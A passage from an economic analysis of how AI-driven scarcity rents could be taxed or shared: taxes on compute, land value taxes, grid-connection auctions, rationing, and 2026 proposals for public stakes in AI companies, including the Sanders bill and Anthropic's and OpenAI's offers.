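A charge above 40 reduces output. At 50, the price rises to 70, shipments fall to 90 and the city collects 4,500. Revenue is highest at 70 shipments, so a city that depends on the money has the same reason as a private owner to keep the dock small.

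The effect on buyers also depends on whether the tax is on shipments or on profit. If a private owner already limits the dock to 70 places, a tax of 20 per shipment leads the owner to cut places to 60, and buyers pay 100 instead of 90. A tax on the owner's profit leaves places at 70 and the price at 90, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it.

A new tax can also miss the people who made the gain. A carrier might have paid 146,000 for a permanent place that yields 40 a day. A tax of 25 a day reduces the value of that place by about 91,000. The buyer bears this loss, while the seller keeps the full price.

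### When more can be built

Suppose investors can add places to the dock at a cost of 15 a day each, and the original 100 cost nothing to run. Investors build until there are 125 places, at which point each earns only 15 a day. The table compares three tax policies, counting gains from the moment AI cut the handling cost.

| | Places | Price | Buyers' gain a day | Income from the original places | Tax revenue |
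|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 125 | 35 | 2,813 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Tax of 10 on every place | 115 | 45 | 1,613 | 1,500 | 1,150 |
| Tax of 10 on the original places only | 125 | 35 | 2,813 | 500 | 1,000 |

If every place is taxed, investors build fewer new ones. The price rises by 10, the full amount of the tax, so the owners of the original places lose nothing. The tax would fall on those owners only until investors had time to build, so buyers can end up paying a permanent tax aimed at a temporary shortage.

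Exempting new places avoids this, but investors have to believe the exemption will last. Once a new place exists, it is as fixed as an old one, and a later government may want to tax it.

Another solution is to tax profits but immediately refund part of the cost of building. Say a factory costs 100 and brings in 112 a year later, and investors need a return of 10 per cent. An ordinary 50 per cent tax on the profit of 12 leaves them with 106, so they don't build. If the government instead pays half the cost and takes half the receipts, investors put in 50 and receive 56, a return of 12 per cent, so they build. The government shares in any income above the ordinary return and in any loss.

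Rewards for innovation are harder to tax well. Korinek and Stiglitz treat innovators' earnings above the cost of innovating as rent, but accept that the prospect of a reward leads people to innovate. Rent and reward are as hard to separate in an AI developer's earnings as in Nvidia's margin. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest several remedies besides taxes, including stronger competition policy, shorter patents and more publicly funded research.

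### Land, permits and grid connections

A tax on land comes closest to doing no economic damage. A land value tax is based on the value of a site without its buildings, so the owner owes the same amount whether they build on it or leave it empty.

Amazon bought land in Virginia for about $3.6 million an acre. For an investor who wants a 5 per cent return, that price implies rent of $180,000 an acre a year. If the county taxed land at 5 per cent of its market value each year, the price would fall to $1.8 million an acre and the tax would be $90,000 an acre. With a return r and a tax rate t, the public receives t/(r + t) of the rent, which is half in this case. A data-centre company that bought after the tax began would pay $90,000 an acre each year in tax and $90,000 to finance the purchase, the same $180,000 total as before. It would need half as much money at the start, which would make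 it easier for smaller companies to buy. But if the tax were introduced now, Amazon would bear the loss in land value, because the housebuilder that sold it the land has already been paid the higher price.

The county could lower the value of that land by rezoning more land, but it would then collect less tax per acre. Assessors would also have to separate the site's value from the value of grid equipment that its owner paid for.

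An auction collects the rent when the public first hands out a right, before anyone can resell it at a profit. Auctions would suit grid connections, because developers would have little reason to make speculative requests if they had to bid and would lose the money if they didn't build. The revenue could pay for new power lines. If the grid company kept the revenue instead, it would earn more by connecting fewer projects.

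But auctions can increase concentration. At the dock, competing carriers bid up to 40 for a place. A carrier that bought all 100 places could leave 30 unused and earn 4,900 a day from the other 70, so it would pay up to 49 a place. A limit on how many places one company can hold prevents this. Selling rights for a fixed term rather than permanently lets the public benefit if AI later makes them more valuable, but gives holders less reason to invest in anything that outlasts the term.

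### Taxes on compute and AI use

Proposals to tax AI itself range from taking a share of companies' pre-tax income to taxing every token, the short piece of text developers use to measure AI use, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The share of a token tax that buyers would pay depends on how quickly the supply of compute can grow.

The pass-through formula for a cost cut under perfect competition also applies to a small tax. If the elasticity of demand is 1 and that of supply is only 0.1 during a shortage, buyers pay about 9 per cent of the tax and the owners of scarce hardware pay the rest. If new factories later raise the elasticity of supply to 10, buyers pay about 91 per cent. The tax would then discourage some of the construction that would have lowered prices.

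Unlike land, compute can also move. If a country taxes data centres on its territory, companies can build the next ones elsewhere and still serve the same customers. If it instead taxes AI use by its residents, companies can't avoid the tax by moving data centres, but residents are likely to pay most of it in the long run.

Jackson and Kanik propose taxing the workers who build AI. In their model, these workers' wages rise faster than total output, while wages fall for workers whom AI can replace. Taxing the builders can keep the replaceable workers at their old standard of living. The tax rate needed to do this rises at first, as the replaceable workers' wages fall, and later declines because a smaller fraction of the builders' growing pay is enough. For every group to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves.

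If one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profit cannot cover the losses of the workers it displaces early in the transition, because those losses grow faster than the profit. The government therefore also needs to tax the people who build AI. Later, the profit is large enough to cover the losses alone. Restoring competition, through a price cap or a tax on the full monopoly profit, always leaves the people who build AI better off after tax than a partial profit tax does.

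A tax on wages does no damage in this model because everyone supplies a fixed amount of labour, much as the supply of land is fixed. Real engineers can move abroad, retire early or choose another career, so a high tax on a small group of them could slow AI development.

### Widening, equal access and rationing

A tax moves the rent to the public, but buyers still pay the same price. The table compares the tax with other ways of dividing the 4,000 a day from the full dock, before any construction costs.

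| | Price | Buyers' gain a day | Owner's income | Public revenue | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner sells access | 60 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Public charge of 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Dock widened to 120 places | 40 | 2,200 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Access fee capped at 10, trucks enter in order of arrival | 60 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Price capped at 20, lottery among buyers | 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

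Widening the dock is the only one of these measures that brings in more shipments. It also weakens the owner's position for as long as the extra places stay in use, whereas a later government can repeal a tax. A government that can widen the dock cheaply should usually do so before it designs a tax. But it may need a tax where the bottleneck is land, which can't be expanded, or while it waits for a new power line, which may take years.

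Requiring the owner to serve every carrier on equal terms prevents favouritism but does not by itself lower prices. The owner can still sell only 70 places and charge every carrier 70 for each. If the rule also caps the fee at 40 and obliges the owner to sell all 100 places, the price to buyers falls from 90 to 60. Buyers gain 2,550 a day and the owner loses 900.

A cap can give such an owner a reason to build. Without one, enlarging the dock to 120 places lowers the owner's income by 1,600 a day. With a cap of 20, the same project raises it from 2,000 to 2,400 a day. Where many investors compete, as in PJM's market for power stations, a cap discourages building because it only reduces what a new competitor can earn.

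Equal terms would be hard to enforce in cloud computing. A customer that commits for five years can fairly expect a lower price than one that rents for a week. During a shortage, a cloud company could also charge a rival the same price as other customers but provide the chips later.

Rationing suits emergencies better than long shortages. In the last row of the table, 140 people want a shipment at a price of 20 but only 100 win one, and some of those winners value it at barely more than 20. This wastes half the potential gain. Letting winners resell their places would recover that loss, but the people who most needed a shipment would have to pay the winners for it. A fixed ration also gives nobody a reason to expand supply.

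### Three proposals for public shares

A public stake gives people a claim on future profit without a new tax each year. But a government that buys shares at the market price pays in advance for all the scarcity income investors expect, and gains only if the company does better than they expect. The value of the US government's 9.9 per cent stake in Intel rose nearly 400 per cent in less than a year, Axios reports, though other chip shares were rising too. Under the main proposals of 2026, companies would instead give shares away, voluntarily or by law.

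| | Stake | Estimated value | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic | $70 billion | None | Shares contributed in October |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | Undecided | Early talks reported in July |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies | $7 trillion | Yes, through a public commission | Introduced in June, not passed |

If all three paid out 5 per cent of these values a year, as only the bill promises to do, each of about 340 million Americans would get $10 a year from Anthropic's fund, $6 from OpenAI's stake and $1,030 under the bill.

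Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers displaced by AI. It holds about 847 million shares, and Anthropic (2026) gives the price at its November initial public offering (IPO) as $83 a share. The board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the last milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50 per cent above the IPO price.

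Anthropic described the commitment as "subject to stockholder approval". Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out that eight days later Anthropic reported that it had contributed the shares, but didn't mention a vote. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, whose board decides what the fund pays out until it approves a governance structure. Other shareholders give up nothing until the fund sells or donates its shares. Cellini's *A Share of the Rent* (2026) notes that a private foundation has to pay out 5 per cent a year but a company of this kind doesn't. On $70 billion, a 5 per cent payout would be $3.5 billion.

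OpenAI's proposal is much less advanced. The company suggested a public wealth fund in April, and in July the Financial Times reported that it had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate the shares and hopes other AI companies will give similar stakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to model the fund on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and it would have to accommodate OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which owns 26 per cent of the business and legally controls it. Cellini found no sign of progress by late October.

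Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. A more serious objection is that the government was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, and as a shareholder it would lose money by delaying them.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June, goes much further. It would take a one-time transfer of half the shares of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. New companies would be included when they reach that size. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.

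The bill covers data centres and computing infrastructure as well as AI models, so it would apply to some of the companies that earn scarcity income now, though probably not to TSMC and SK hynix, which are foreign. The other two proposals cover only model developers, and Anthropic, for example, is far less profitable than its hardware suppliers.

The promised payments are doubtful. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Paying out five per cent of $7 trillion would require $350 billion a year. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year in total, more than twice Nvidia's latest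 annualised operating profit.

The bill could also protect existing companies from competition. They would pay once and could then expand without paying again, but investors in a start-up would lose half their stake if it succeeded. If 100 invested in a start-up has a one in ten chance of becoming 1,500, it is worth 150 on average before the tax and 75 after it, so investors would not fund the start-up.

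*Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would create a new regulatory regime for the technology industry. In June, Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill and President Trump could veto it. Trump has expressed interest in giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, but has not endorsed this plan.

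### Whether dividends without votes reduce power

The largest gifts of shares so far would hardly change who controls the companies. In October, Elon Musk promised every child in America one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Cellini values the gift at about $10.5 billion, or $146 a child. Musk controls more than 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes, and Bloomberg Opinion calculated that the gift would reduce that by about a tenth of a percentage point.

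Anthropic separates income from control even more completely. Its co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares contributed to the public benefit fund have a claim on profits but no vote. They would generally gain votes if the fund transferred them to an outside owner, but all ordinary shareholders together have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), but the founders and employees together can overrule it, on Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

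Dividends can still give people some power. Someone with an independent income can refuse bad work or spend time on politics, and owners who receive less have less to spend on influence. A payment of $10 a year would have almost no effect on this, but $1,000 might matter to a poor family.

Sanders's plan would change who controls large AI companies. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. With exactly half of the votes in every large AI company, it could block any decision that needed a majority but would need other shareholders' support to pass one. A president who gained control of the commission could use it against critics or to favour one company, and companies with the same half-owner might compete less. Control would still be concentrated, but in public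 hands, which is safer only if the commission remains independent.

Any public stake, with or without voting rights, also gives the public a reason to tolerate scarcity. If the city owned half of a dock that sold access, enlarging the dock from 100 places to 120 would reduce the city's dividends by 800 a day, even though buyers would gain 2,200. Voters who received the dividends but rarely bought shipments might oppose the expansion.

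Some investors have influence through contracts, even without votes. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, mostly or entirely in non-voting shares. But suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. A government could also negotiate contractual rights, such as a guaranteed amount of compute for hospitals and universities during a shortage, and enforce them without owning shares.
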